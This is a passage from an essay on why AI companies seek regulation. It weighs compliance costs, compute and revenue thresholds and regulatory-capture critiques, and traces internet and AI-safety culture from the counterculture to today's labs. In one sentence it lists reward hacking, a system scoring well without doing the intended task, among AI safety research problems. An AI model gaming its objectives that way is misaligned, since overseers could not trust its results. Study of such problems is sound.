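The best-known published estimates suggest that $20 million is far too high for a disclosure law like SB 53, which mostly covers documents the leading companies already write. Published estimates are scarce, however, and these concern a different law. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated for the European Commission in 2021 that the quality-management system in the draft EU AI Act would cost a company €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. Those duties applied to products such as hiring software rather than frontier models.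 At €71,000 a year, even the $100 million company would spend less than a tenth of a percent of its revenue.

Amodei's 2026 proposals would cost considerably more. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the June framework would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days, hire at least one independent evaluator and have security good enough to resist foreign governments. A figure of $20 million may be too low for these duties, which makes the critics' arithmetic matter more. However, Anthropic proposed tying fines to a company's global revenue, so a large company would pay more for the same offence.

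### Where the thresholds fall

The laws and proposals use two kinds of threshold, the size of the company and the amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic.

| Rule | Training computation | Company size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs, costing over $100 million | No separate test | Vetoed in 2024 |
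| SB 53, California | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Over $500 million in revenue for most duties | Law |
| RAISE Act, New York | Above 10²⁶ FLOPs | Over $500 million in revenue | Law |
| Anthropic's June 2026 framework | Above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion in AI research and development | Proposal |

Amodei relied heavily on these exemptions when he answered the charge of regulatory capture in an August 2026 post on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies down and help smaller competitors. He added that SB 53 and SB 1047 completely exempted companies below a certain size, and that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047. His claim of a complete exemption is nearly true of SB 53. A smaller company that trains a model above 10²⁶ FLOPs is exempt from the more demanding duties, but it still has to publish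 basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents.

These thresholds are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the capture theory, because a company that wanted to hurt start-ups with paperwork would not ask lawmakers to exempt them from it. Andreessen's venture-capital firm, a16z, invests in start-ups and has been among the fiercest critics of AI regulation, but its *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* recommends this type of exemption. The firm argues that thresholds based on computation or training cost can't separate large companies from small ones, because both are trying to build successful models. It would still rather regulate how people use AI than how companies develop it.

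David Sacks still thinks the June threshold is a trap. Sacks is a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. In October 2026, after Anthropic's draft bill began to circulate in Congress, he conceded that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. But he warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He argues that the threshold would reach developers of much less capable systems, because the leading models take about 10²⁷ FLOPs to train, a hundred times more than the threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). He also argues that only better-funded laboratories could absorb the fixed costs.

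He is right that 10²⁵ FLOPs is no longer very much. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that speed, 10²⁵ operations take about seven million chip-hours, or roughly $14 million at $2 an hour, and newer chips do it for less. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so the computation threshold by itself protects very few companies.

Whether the rules burden start-ups therefore depends almost entirely on the company-size test. Under the June framework, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would be exempt however large its model was, unless it also spent more than $1 billion on research. A company that did spend that much would lose at most 2% of its research budget to a rule that cost it $20 million. Sacks's word "eventually" matters because successful start-ups do grow past $500 million, and some in AI have done so very quickly.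 His objection is strong if a bill drops the size test or freezes the threshold for a decade, but fairly weak if Congress keeps the test and raises the threshold as the industry grows.

Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year, but those reviews could make the rules stricter. The Decoder reports that the company expects dangerous models to need less and less computation, and that it eventually wants thresholds based on what a model can do. Sacks wants the threshold to rise as the leading companies advance, while Anthropic wants it to depend on the danger. If cheaper models become dangerous, Anthropic's approach will bring smaller companies under the rules. People who believe in the danger will probably accept this for the sake of safety, while those who don't will see it as closing the market to competitors.

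### Small custom models

Many start-ups take an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numbers needed to run it, and train it further on their own data for one type of work. Sacks argues that these focused models put pressure on companies like Anthropic because they are cheaper and faster and still perform well enough. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) gives two of his examples, the coding company Cursor and Mira Murati's start-up Thinking Machines, both of which he said had built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from China.

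Whether a law would cover a custom model depends partly on whether it counts the computation used to train the original model. SB 53 counts that computation plus any the developer adds. By a standard rule of thumb, Kimi K2.5 took roughly 6 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train, which is far below California's threshold but more than half of Anthropic's, 10²⁵. A start-up that customised a somewhat larger open model could exceed Anthropic's threshold before doing any training of its own, and then only the company-size test would exempt it.

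Amodei's position on China supports Sacks's argument better than the thresholds do. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei combined his November principles with a call for strong controls on chip exports, blocks on China's remote access to data centres and a crackdown on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). These measures would make it harder for Chinese companies to produce the cheap open models that American start-ups build on, and would cost Anthropic very little. This is close to a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, but there is also a serious national-security argument for each measure, made by many people with nothing to sell, whom Yandle would call Baptists.

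Amodei replies that open models do less for competition than people suppose. He thinks AI concentrates power even without regulation, because whoever has the most computing power gets the best results. Publishing a model's weights shifts some of that power to the owners of chips, who are largely the same few companies. He says he wants rules that allow open models while dealing with their particular risks. That's a reasonable answer about the top of the market, but it matters less to Cursor's customers, who may only need a good coding model at a low price.

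### Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018, provides good evidence that a technology law can help the largest companies. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the vendors that supplied them with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. A week after the law took effect, the websites were using about 15% fewer vendors, and they were more likely to have dropped small vendors than large ones.

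Concentration among the vendors in Europe rose by 17%. The usual measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. If two companies with half the market each shifted to 70% and 30%, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.58, a similar increase of 16%. Vendors owned by Google and Facebook gained the most. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

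The study shows that a law can favour big companies even when its supporters meant to restrain them. The finding applies only partly to AI. The GDPR applied to vendors of every size, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt small companies from most or all of their requirements. Vendors' compliance costs also may not have been the main reason the law favoured big vendors. Websites could be held responsible for what their vendors did with personal data, so they had good reason to keep the vendors they trusted.

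Something like this could happen in AI despite an exemption. If the government tests only frontier models, a bank or hospital may come to treat a passed test as a seal of approval and avoid a start-up whose model nobody has tested. Large customers could also demand the same paperwork from every supplier. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that start-ups dispute the claim that revenue exemptions spare them the burden. Pressure from customers might be the reason. Frazier recommends looking at what companies experience rather than at the wording of any one bill. Nobody has yet done a study of SB 53 comparable to the European one.

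### Does pacing help the leader?

Amodei's most recent requests are mostly about speed, and fixed costs do little to explain them. If companies have to wait before using their new models, the leading company may lose the most. In his August post, Amodei said that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would slow the very best models without constraining companies that were catching up. He concluded that this "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs".

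Whether regulation erodes or protects a leading AI company's lead depends on how the law is designed. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some scale of capability, its rival's scores 80, and both improve by 10 points a month. The rival is two months behind. If a law holds the leader at 100 until its safety measures improve, the rival catches up in two months. If the law instead limits both companies to 5 points a month, the rival stays 20 points behind and needs four months to reach the leader's present level.

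Amodei's November principles contain both types of rule. His pacing principle, with its capability thresholds, resembles the first law. His speed limit is more like the second, at least if it binds the leader and its nearest rivals equally. He wants the law to cover companies near the frontier as well as those at it, so OpenAI and Google could reasonably worry that it would preserve the companies' ranking at the time it passed. Smaller companies further back would gain under either rule, as he says.

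### Who writes the rules

The complaint that large AI companies want rules for their own advantage is about as old as their requests. In November 2023, after President Biden ordered officials to develop guidelines for testing AI models, Martin Casado of a16z objected that OpenAI, Anthropic and their large backers "do not speak for the vast majority of people" who had contributed to the industry. Slashdot's *Big Tech Wants AI Regulation. The Rest of Silicon Valley is Skeptical* reproduces his remarks from the Washington Post. Casado thought most engineers and entrepreneurs were too busy building to lobby. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy". Both men invest in start-ups, so they had as clear a financial interest in the outcome as Altman did.

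Around the time of Altman's Senate testimony, Steven Sinofsky, who used to run Microsoft's Windows division, agreed that a leading company which begs for regulation is attempting capture, but he attributed this mainly to hubris. In his view, such a company assumes that its lead is huge and that it knows where the technology is going. He thought early leaders were almost always wrong about the direction. His favourite example was AT&T, which settled an antitrust case in 1982 by giving up its local telephone companies and keeping long-distance calls. It expected long distance to be the future and treated mobile phones as an afterthought. If Sinofsky is right, a company can get the rules it wants and still lose, leaving the public with rules for the wrong product.

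Amodei also worried about laws written too early, which was one reason he asked only for transparency until 2026. But if the danger is real, following Sinofsky's advice to wait could hurt people outside the AI companies, whereas AT&T's mistake about mobile phones hurt mainly AT&T.

Sacks would leave safety to the companies and the courts. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and he expects a regulatory agency to become a "DMV for AI", a reference to US state motor-vehicle offices, which Americans associate with long queues. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than make them seek approval. In a September interview with Bloomberg, relayed by the Chinese outlet Ifeng, he called transparency and auditing standards a good idea if the auditors were truly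 independent. But he said that companies should make their products safe without asking for antitrust or liability exemptions in return.

Liability avoids much of the fixed-cost problem, because a company pays only if it causes harm. Its weakness is that no company can pay out more than it is worth. That hardly matters for a faulty chatbot, but a company that contributed to a pandemic would be bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it too little reason to be careful. According to Stanton, Amodei argued in November for a law on related grounds, saying that a single careless company could endanger everyone, however safely the others behaved.

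Kahn responded to Sacks by comparing AI to restaurants. He noted that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules, and argued that the public is better off with the rules even though big chains probably find compliance easier. He may be right about regulation in general, but the comparison makes AI look more open to small competitors than it is. Opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, and one restaurant can't serve every diner the way one model could serve most users.

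Karpf's objection is harder to answer because he believes Amodei is sincere. He argues that Amodei wants the government to require the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a law would raise rivals' costs even if they were the same size as Anthropic. If Anthropic already spends $20 million a year on a practice, a law requiring it adds nothing to Anthropic's costs, while an equally large competitor that doesn't follow the practice would have to start spending the full $20 million. The same would be true of any company that adopted a good practice and then asked for a law requiring it, even if the company had no thought of profit. Karpf's remedy is for the government to decide what the rules should be, keep the companies out of the drafting, and enforce the rules itself.

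Karpf used the embedded evaluators as his example. He wrote that bank supervisors have influence because the government can impose severe fines, whereas evaluators with desks at Anthropic would depend on the company's goodwill. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the employees around them would eventually apply for jobs there, he argued, and matching those employees' salaries would require money from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compared the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its books.

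Anthropic has addressed some of this criticism. Its June framework would require evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and would have them rated and assigned so that companies couldn't choose the most lenient. In November Amodei asked Congress to make embedded evaluators compulsory, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But in August he had also supported Hassabis's proposal for a body like FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by them and answers to a federal agency. Karpf would probably object to that too. Someone would still have to pay the evaluators enough to keep them, and the obvious source of funding other than the AI companies is the taxpayer.

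## The view that the two fields have different cultures

Engineers and founders pick up much of their attitude to government from their colleagues and the stories those colleagues tell about the field's past. On this view, internet builders opposed regulation partly because the people around them did, and AI builders ask for it because they entered a field where many people already worried about AI.

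The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations tend to keep features they acquired when they began. The same could happen in a whole field if its founders decide whom to distrust and hire people who agree, and newcomers learn these attitudes as normal. AI safety researchers have used the internet as a warning about this. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a guide to research on catastrophic risk, notes that the designers of many early internet protocols did not have safety and security in mind. It suggests that early safety work can have "founder effects", a term from genetics for the large influence that the few individuals who start a population have on its later make-up.

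### Hippies, soldiers and computers

In the winter of 1964, students marching for free speech at Berkeley hung computer punch cards around their necks. One wore a sign adapted from the cards' instructions: "Please do not fold, bend, spindle or mutilate me". The students associated computers with bureaucracy and war. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the Stanford scholar Fred Turner asks how computers had become symbols of personal freedom by the 1990s.

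His answer centres on a part of the counterculture that he calls the New Communalists. While other young radicals organised political parties and marched against the Vietnam War, the New Communalists gave up on politics. Tens of thousands of people left to start communes between 1967 and 1970, and many expected small-scale technology and changes in consciousness to transform society. Stewart Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog* for them in 1968. It featured fringed deerskin jackets and geodesic domes alongside the latest Hewlett-Packard calculators. In 1985 Brand brought hippies and technologists together again on the WELL, an early online forum. People from his network, including Barlow, helped create the magazine *Wired* in 1993.

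*Wired* featured telecommunications executives and conservative politicians who wanted government to deregulate the technology industries, and it put Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, on its cover. In Turner's view, the communards had a lot in common with Gingrich from the start, because they had already rejected politics and embraced technology and enterprise. He therefore does not think that business hijacked the counterculture.

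This history fits Barlow's declaration very well, since communes also tried to govern themselves, but it fits the protocol engineers less well. The people in Brand's circle were mostly writers, publishers and entrepreneurs who explained computers to the public, and Turner's account is strongest on how they became the internet's spokesmen.

*The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) gave this outlook its best-known name. The two British media scholars described it as a mixture of "the free-wheeling spirit of the hippies and the entrepreneurial zeal of the yuppies", and thought it was popular because it was ambiguous. People on the left could look forward to an electronic agora where everyone would speak without fear of censorship, and people on the right to an electronic marketplace where government would leave entrepreneurs alone. Believers did not have to choose between these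 futures as long as both seemed to require the government to keep out.

Barbrook and Cameron pointed out that taxpayers had paid for much more than the early internet. IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one during the Korean War. Even the Californian way of life relied on taxpayer-funded irrigation, highways and universities. Turner adds that the informal, collaborative style of work associated with the counterculture also flourished in military laboratories during the Second World War and the Cold War.

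The government helped fund the early internet, so the internet doesn't show what happens when government stays away. That funding doesn't discredit the campaign against the Clipper chip, since a researcher can take a government grant and still reasonably object when the government wants to read everyone's email. *The Californian Ideology* is a polemic, and it gives little evidence of how many working engineers held the views it attacks.

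### What engineers learned from the standards war

The engineers had their own reasons to distrust official bodies. In 1975 an international group whose first chairman was Vint Cerf, later one of the internet's main designers, proposed a standard for sending data as separate blocks that could take different routes. The telecommunications standards committee, dominated by telephone engineers, rejected it as too risky and untested. Cerf was so discouraged that he resigned as chairman, according to Russell's 2013 history in *IEEE Spectrum*. He left Stanford for the Defense Department's research agency and helped direct the internet's development among a small community of the agency's contractors.

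Many of his former colleagues joined the rival project, OSI, which was open to any interested party and required each standard to pass through four stages. Delegates complained about the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". One American delegate said IBM's representatives played the others "like a violin" by exploiting these disputes.

Governments backed OSI anyway. In 1988 the US Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to use the OSI standard in all computers they bought after August 1990. An article from the Internet Hall of Fame claims that almost every country's government "actively opposed Internet adoption". By the mid-1990s OSI had failed. The internet's protocols already worked and cost nothing, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards one at a time.

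The engineers had watched official committees lose for more than a decade to a small group that wrote software and tried it out. "Rough consensus and running code" fairly described the winning approach, which helps to explain why the engineers were so angry with their own board in 1992. But Russell's history also shows how much the winners depended on a powerful sponsor. The Defense Department's agency paid researchers to build the protocols into popular operating systems. On 1 January 1983 it stopped supporting the old protocols, so its contractors had to switch to stay connected.

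Veterans of OSI and the internet still disagree about which project was more democratic. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, a mailing-list exchange, John Day (2026) compared OSI's process to representative democracy and joked that an IETF meeting resembled a Communist Party congress. Day had worked on both projects and considered both results technically poor. In the same exchange, Crocker objected that central funding does not automatically mean central decisions, because the internet's designers had to win agreement from highly independent colleagues.

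The standards war gave engineers a good reason to distrust committees that design technology before anyone has tried it, but it was much weaker evidence about other kinds of law. For example, the failure of OSI doesn't suggest that a website should be free to sell its visitors' personal data.

### How the worry reached the laboratories

The hippies read Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. According to Turner, they found comfort in his picture of the world as a single pattern of information. Wiener can also be counted as a forerunner of AI safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which he warned that as machines grew more capable, the catastrophe of their "dominance" came nearer.

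The two fields also share a more recent ancestor. Barbrook and Cameron mocked the "Extropian cult", a group of mostly libertarian Californians who expected technology to overcome ageing and other human limits. In the 1990s the group's mailing list included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the AI safety tradition to these two men. Yudkowsky, who is self-taught, started an institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI, and only later decided that such AI would probably be dangerous. Bostrom published the influential book *Superintelligence* in 2014.

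The cultural explanation doesn't fit two founders of AI safety well, because they came out of a libertarian scene close to Barlow's. They can't have inherited a fondness for regulation from that scene, and they came to fear the technology before they favored regulating it.

Their worry spread to the companies through a fairly small number of people. The libertarian investor Peter Thiel funded an annual conference held by Yudkowsky's institute. LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, records that Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind, which Hassabis founded in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, also invested, after Yudkowsky's writing had persuaded him that AI was dangerous. In an online discussion titled *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn called one account of his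 role "moderately misleading", because he had missed the first round of funding and ended up with about 1% of the company.

By 2015 the concern had reached mainstream researchers. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a conference in Puerto Rico that January as a landmark. A second conference was held in 2017 at Asilomar, where the biologists had gathered in 1975, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles it produced. Belfield also found that the AI community had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. AI researchers were therefore used to advising governments well before ChatGPT.

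OpenAI came out of the same conversations. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the email, in which Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The Verge, drawing on exhibits in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, described another email from that year in which Altman mentioned a "regulation letter" and offered to leave Musk off the list of public signatories. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

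The emails are good evidence that Altman didn't invent his interest in regulation to protect OpenAI's market, since OpenAI did not yet exist. They are weaker evidence of his private beliefs, because he was courting a rich donor who had publicly called for oversight of AI the year before, and he gave up nothing by supporting regulation that nobody had written. But Altman had also publicly called on governments to regulate superhuman AI in a blog post that March, in which he thanked Dario Amodei, among others, for reading drafts.

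Amodei helped turn the philosophers' fears into ordinary research. He was a lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which set out five problems an engineer could work on: how to prevent harmful side effects, stop systems from earning a high score without doing the intended task, supervise work too large for people to check, let systems experiment safely, and make them behave well in unfamiliar conditions. He then joined OpenAI, and in 2021 he and several colleagues left to found Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large investment round, and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire later convicted of fraud, led the next. Bankman-Fried was also a major donor to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often give priority to preventing human extinction.

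Each of the three companies first responded to the danger with a private arrangement. DeepMind's founders got Google to promise an ethics board when it bought them in 2014, OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and Anthropic created a trust with the power to choose some of its directors. The founders feared careless owners and competitors, and tried to keep the technology in their own hands, which they considered safer. Barlow's promise that cyberspace would deal with wrongs "by our means" was fairly similar.

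### Hiring for belief

In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how this community sustains itself. They call it an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They looked at web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

The argument begins with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job building language models at a technology company and spends evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Money made this path easier to follow. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many of the community's organisations and projects, and the community survived the fund's collapse that year.

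A company can end up with mostly employees who worry about AI without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 engineers are qualified for a job and 200 of them are very worried about AI. If a company known for its safety work attracts applications from 30% of the worried engineers and 5% of the rest, 60 of its 100 applicants will be very worried.

| Stage | Very worried | Others | Share very worried |
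|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified engineers | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Applicants (30% and 5%) | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Hired (half and a quarter) | 30 | 10 | 75% |

In the last row, interviewers prefer people who care about the company's mission, so they hire half of the worried applicants and a quarter of the others. The share of worried engineers rises from a fifth to three-quarters, although nobody has changed their mind. The percentages are invented, but any company with a strong reputation, including one known for despising regulation, will select employees this way to some extent.

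A new employee at this company may feel that the danger must be real because most of her colleagues believe in it. But their agreement is weak evidence, since the belief helped get them hired. Ahmed and her colleagues make the broader point that outsiders need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites their study on the risk of an intellectual monoculture that relies heavily on trust and reputation, and proposes that safety researchers publish their work in a form that outsiders can check. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its problems by building their own institutions outside the universities.

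A survey of safety researchers can't settle how dangerous AI is, because people who already think it is dangerous are more likely to enter the field. This selection doesn't make their belief wrong. Volcanologists are unusually likely to think that volcanoes matter, and they are still the right people to ask about an eruption.

### Two ways to keep authority

Boundary work is a profession's effort to define what counts as its expertise and who may judge it. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983, and one of his examples resembles the encryption disputes of the 1990s. American officials wanted to restrict the publication of research that might help the Soviet Union. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded by separating science, which it said should mostly stay open, from technology, which the Soviets obtained mainly by means other than published research. Officials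 who accepted that distinction would leave most scientists alone. Internet engineers drew a similar line when they decided that a standards body was the wrong place to design wiretaps.

Andrew Abbott argued in *The System of Professions* (1988) that professions compete for jurisdiction, the recognised right to deal with a type of problem. In the United States, for example, clergymen, neurologists and psychiatrists competed to treat people's personal troubles. A profession can win full control or settle for less, such as the right to advise whoever is in charge.

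Asking for regulation can also be a way to claim authority over a problem. When an AI executive warns of rogue systems and engineered viruses, the natural people to consult are those who know how the models work. If the main danger were unfair hiring software, a government might turn to employment lawyers. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), finds that safety researchers and organisations often talk as if their field were mainly about catastrophes that future systems might cause, although on the simplest definition it includes any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. The narrower meaning leaves out many people who study present harms, usually under the name of AI ethics, and they may then have less say when a government sets up a safety institute.

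Builders in both fields can claim to be the only competent judges of their technology. Early internet builders could use that claim to ask officials to leave the technology to them, while AI builders can use it to ask officials to listen to their warnings about its dangers.

Amodei offers to give up more power than Barlow did. If Congress passed Amodei's November plan, an official could stop Anthropic from training a model, whereas Barlow offered governments nothing. People who care most about keeping authority should prefer voluntary promises or an advisory role, and some AI companies ask for little more than that.

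Gil Eyal's work suggests that even a company that gave up formal power might keep much of its influence. In a 2013 article on the rise in autism diagnoses, Eyal argued that expertise belongs to a network of people, tools, ideas and institutions. Parents of autistic children joined therapists and researchers in such a network, and their methods gained influence as more people used them. Showing that an AI model is dangerous also depends on a network of tests, outside evaluators, computing power and access to the model, and an AI company controls several of these. If government inspectors learn to use a company's tests and its definition of danger, the company may shape the decisions those inspectors make.

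These theories are a useful reminder that asking for regulation doesn't always mean surrendering authority. But they fit refusals and requests equally well, so they can't explain why early internet builders refused regulation while AI builders ask for it.

### Technology founders in 2017

The Californian Ideology had not died out before the AI boom, according to a survey of American technology entrepreneurs reported in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). If it had, AI leaders' requests for regulation would need less explaining. In February 2017, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra contacted 4,245 founders and chief executives from a commercial database of technology companies. They received 691 responses (16%) and analysed the 603 from US citizens and residents. Most of these respondents were millionaires.

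The entrepreneurs were not libertarians in the usual sense. Three-quarters had supported Hillary Clinton in 2016, 82% favoured universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and only 23.5% said they would like to live in a society where government provided nothing except defence and police. But their views on regulation were close to those of Republican donors. For example, 82% thought the government should make it easier to fire workers, and 70% opposed regulating Uber as strictly as taxis.

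Broockman and colleagues also asked people to choose among four combinations of views on regulation and redistribution. The table gives the share who thought government should not tightly regulate business but should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes.

| Group | Share |
|---|---|
| Technology entrepreneurs | 60.1% |
| Stanford computer science students (2018) | 57% |
| Stanford biology students (2018) | 39% |
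| Democrats in the general public | 36.3% |
| Democratic donors | 34.7% |
| Millionaires in the general public | 30.3% |
| Republican donors | 20.9% |

Self-interest could explain the entrepreneurs' views, so the researchers tested it with an experiment. They asked half of the entrepreneurs whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares at busy times, and 93% said it was. They asked the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday, and 96% said yes, although none of them stood to gain from higher flower prices. Most Democrats in the general public thought the florists were being unfair. The students' answers are also evidence against self-interest, because those who had chosen computer science already shared the entrepreneurs' views before they had companies to protect. Some may have been thinking of their future businesses, but that would be unlikely to make them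 side with florists.

A single survey can't show how opinions had changed since the 1990s. It also asked about drones, self-driving cars and internet companies but not about AI catastrophes, so a founder who disliked taxi rules might still have wanted rules for superintelligence. But it does show that a general dislike of regulation was common among technology founders two years after Altman promised Musk that he would support all regulation. Some in the AI industry still defend that dislike. *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology is Alive and Well* (Schneider, 2025) quotes Marc Andreessen as saying that the ideology "was real and correct".

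### Engineers who never joined

Most AI engineers never belonged to the safety community. Many took the job because the work was interesting or well paid, and the Stanford results suggest that computer science graduates tend to have doubts about regulation when they start work. Anyone who attributes the companies' requests to the writings of Yudkowsky and Bostrom has to explain why those writings should matter to people who haven't read them.

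The best reply is that the requests come mainly from company leaders. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk all had close ties to the safety community before they ran large AI companies. So did Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now argues for regulation at Microsoft. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Meta's leaders had much weaker ties and have been the least willing to ask for limits. Satya Nadella is an exception, because he had no such ties but welcomed the September plan. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of people, and Huang's chip sales would explain his position just as well.

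Culture seems to matter less among employees. The July letter did best at Anthropic, where selection for belief is probably strongest, as the theory would predict, but most employees there did not sign it. Some who did may have been persuaded more by evidence they saw at work than by culture.

Culture also explains timing poorly, because people's backgrounds change much more slowly than their positions on a bill. Altman had the same intellectual background when he proposed licences in 2023 as when he argued against government approval in 2025.

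## The view that circumstances changed, not people

On this view, internet builders and AI builders both sought the rules that suited them, and they look like opposites because they faced different governments, courts, voters and markets. One reason to think so is that circumstances can change much faster than a field's culture. The view implies that Altman would have sued over the Communications Decency Act if he had run an online service in 1996, and that the executives of America Online would be asking for safety tests if they ran a frontier AI company today.

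Nobody can run that experiment. But some internet companies lasted long enough to meet new circumstances, and several of them asked for regulation.

### Threats to speech and threats to products

The Communications Decency Act threatened people with prison for what they wrote, and the Clipper chip would have let officials listen to their calls. Testing a model for help with biological weapons takes its developer time and money, but it doesn't let anyone read customers' messages. A librarian who joined the lawsuit against the Act's indecency ban would probably have accepted fire inspections at the library without changing her views on censorship.

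Anthropic has also resisted the government in a dispute closer to those of the 1990s. In February 2026 the Defense Department gave the company an ultimatum to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic refused, the department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued, partly on First Amendment grounds. The dispute was over a contract, not a law. A few months later, the same company asked Congress for mandatory safety tests.

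The weakness of this argument is that AI companies helped choose the rules the government might impose on them. Senators came up with the indecency ban themselves, whereas Altman proposed the licence. The difference in the rules helps explain why AI builders haven't fought product regulation the way internet builders fought censorship, but not why some of them suggested it.

### What the courts would protect

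Internet builders could reasonably expect to win in court. American judges almost never let the government require permission before someone publishes, so a licensing scheme for websites would have had very little chance even before the Supreme Court's decision in Reno v. ACLU. In 1999 a federal appeals panel also ruled that the mathematician Daniel Bernstein's encryption code was speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court took a similar view of source code in 2000.

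Nobody knows how far this protection extends to AI models. A programmer can learn from reading source code, but a person who looks at a model's weights sees only a huge list of numbers. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her lawsuit against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. Section 230 may not protect AI companies either, because it covers what other people post and a chatbot composes its own answers. Cox and Wyden, who wrote it, have both said they don't think it applies.

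The law on physical harm is just as unsettled. CSIS describes the first American case in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Uber's software had failed to recognise the victim as a pedestrian, but prosecutors charged the person in the driver's seat, not the company.

A company that is unsure of its rights has some reason to want clear rules. Meyer (2023), in *It’s not just A.I. companies begging for more regulation*, counted certainty among the AI leaders' motives, since a known rule is better for business than a nasty surprise later. But uncertainty can also lead companies to ask for immunity, as the online services did after the Prodigy ruling. Altman didn't ask for immunity in 2023, and Amodei rejected a shield from lawsuits in November 2026. The legal difference therefore explains internet builders' confidence better than AI builders' requests for regulation.

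### The regret over social media

Leaving online commerce alone was popular in both parties in 1997, when the Clinton administration's Framework told governments to let the private sector lead. As late as 2015, according to a survey cited by CSIS, 74% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country. After the 2016 election, the parties turned against social media for different reasons. By 2018, 64% of Republicans believed the platforms favoured liberal views, while Democrats increasingly wanted them to remove more harmful material.

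When Altman testified in May 2023, he spoke to senators who wished Congress had acted sooner on social media. "We failed to seize that moment", Blumenthal said in the hearing transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He blamed that failure for toxic content and for predators who reached children online. Durbin said the committee had just unanimously approved four bills on child abuse, after a delay of almost two decades. A chief executive who told these senators not to regulate AI would have reminded them of the companies they regretted trusting.

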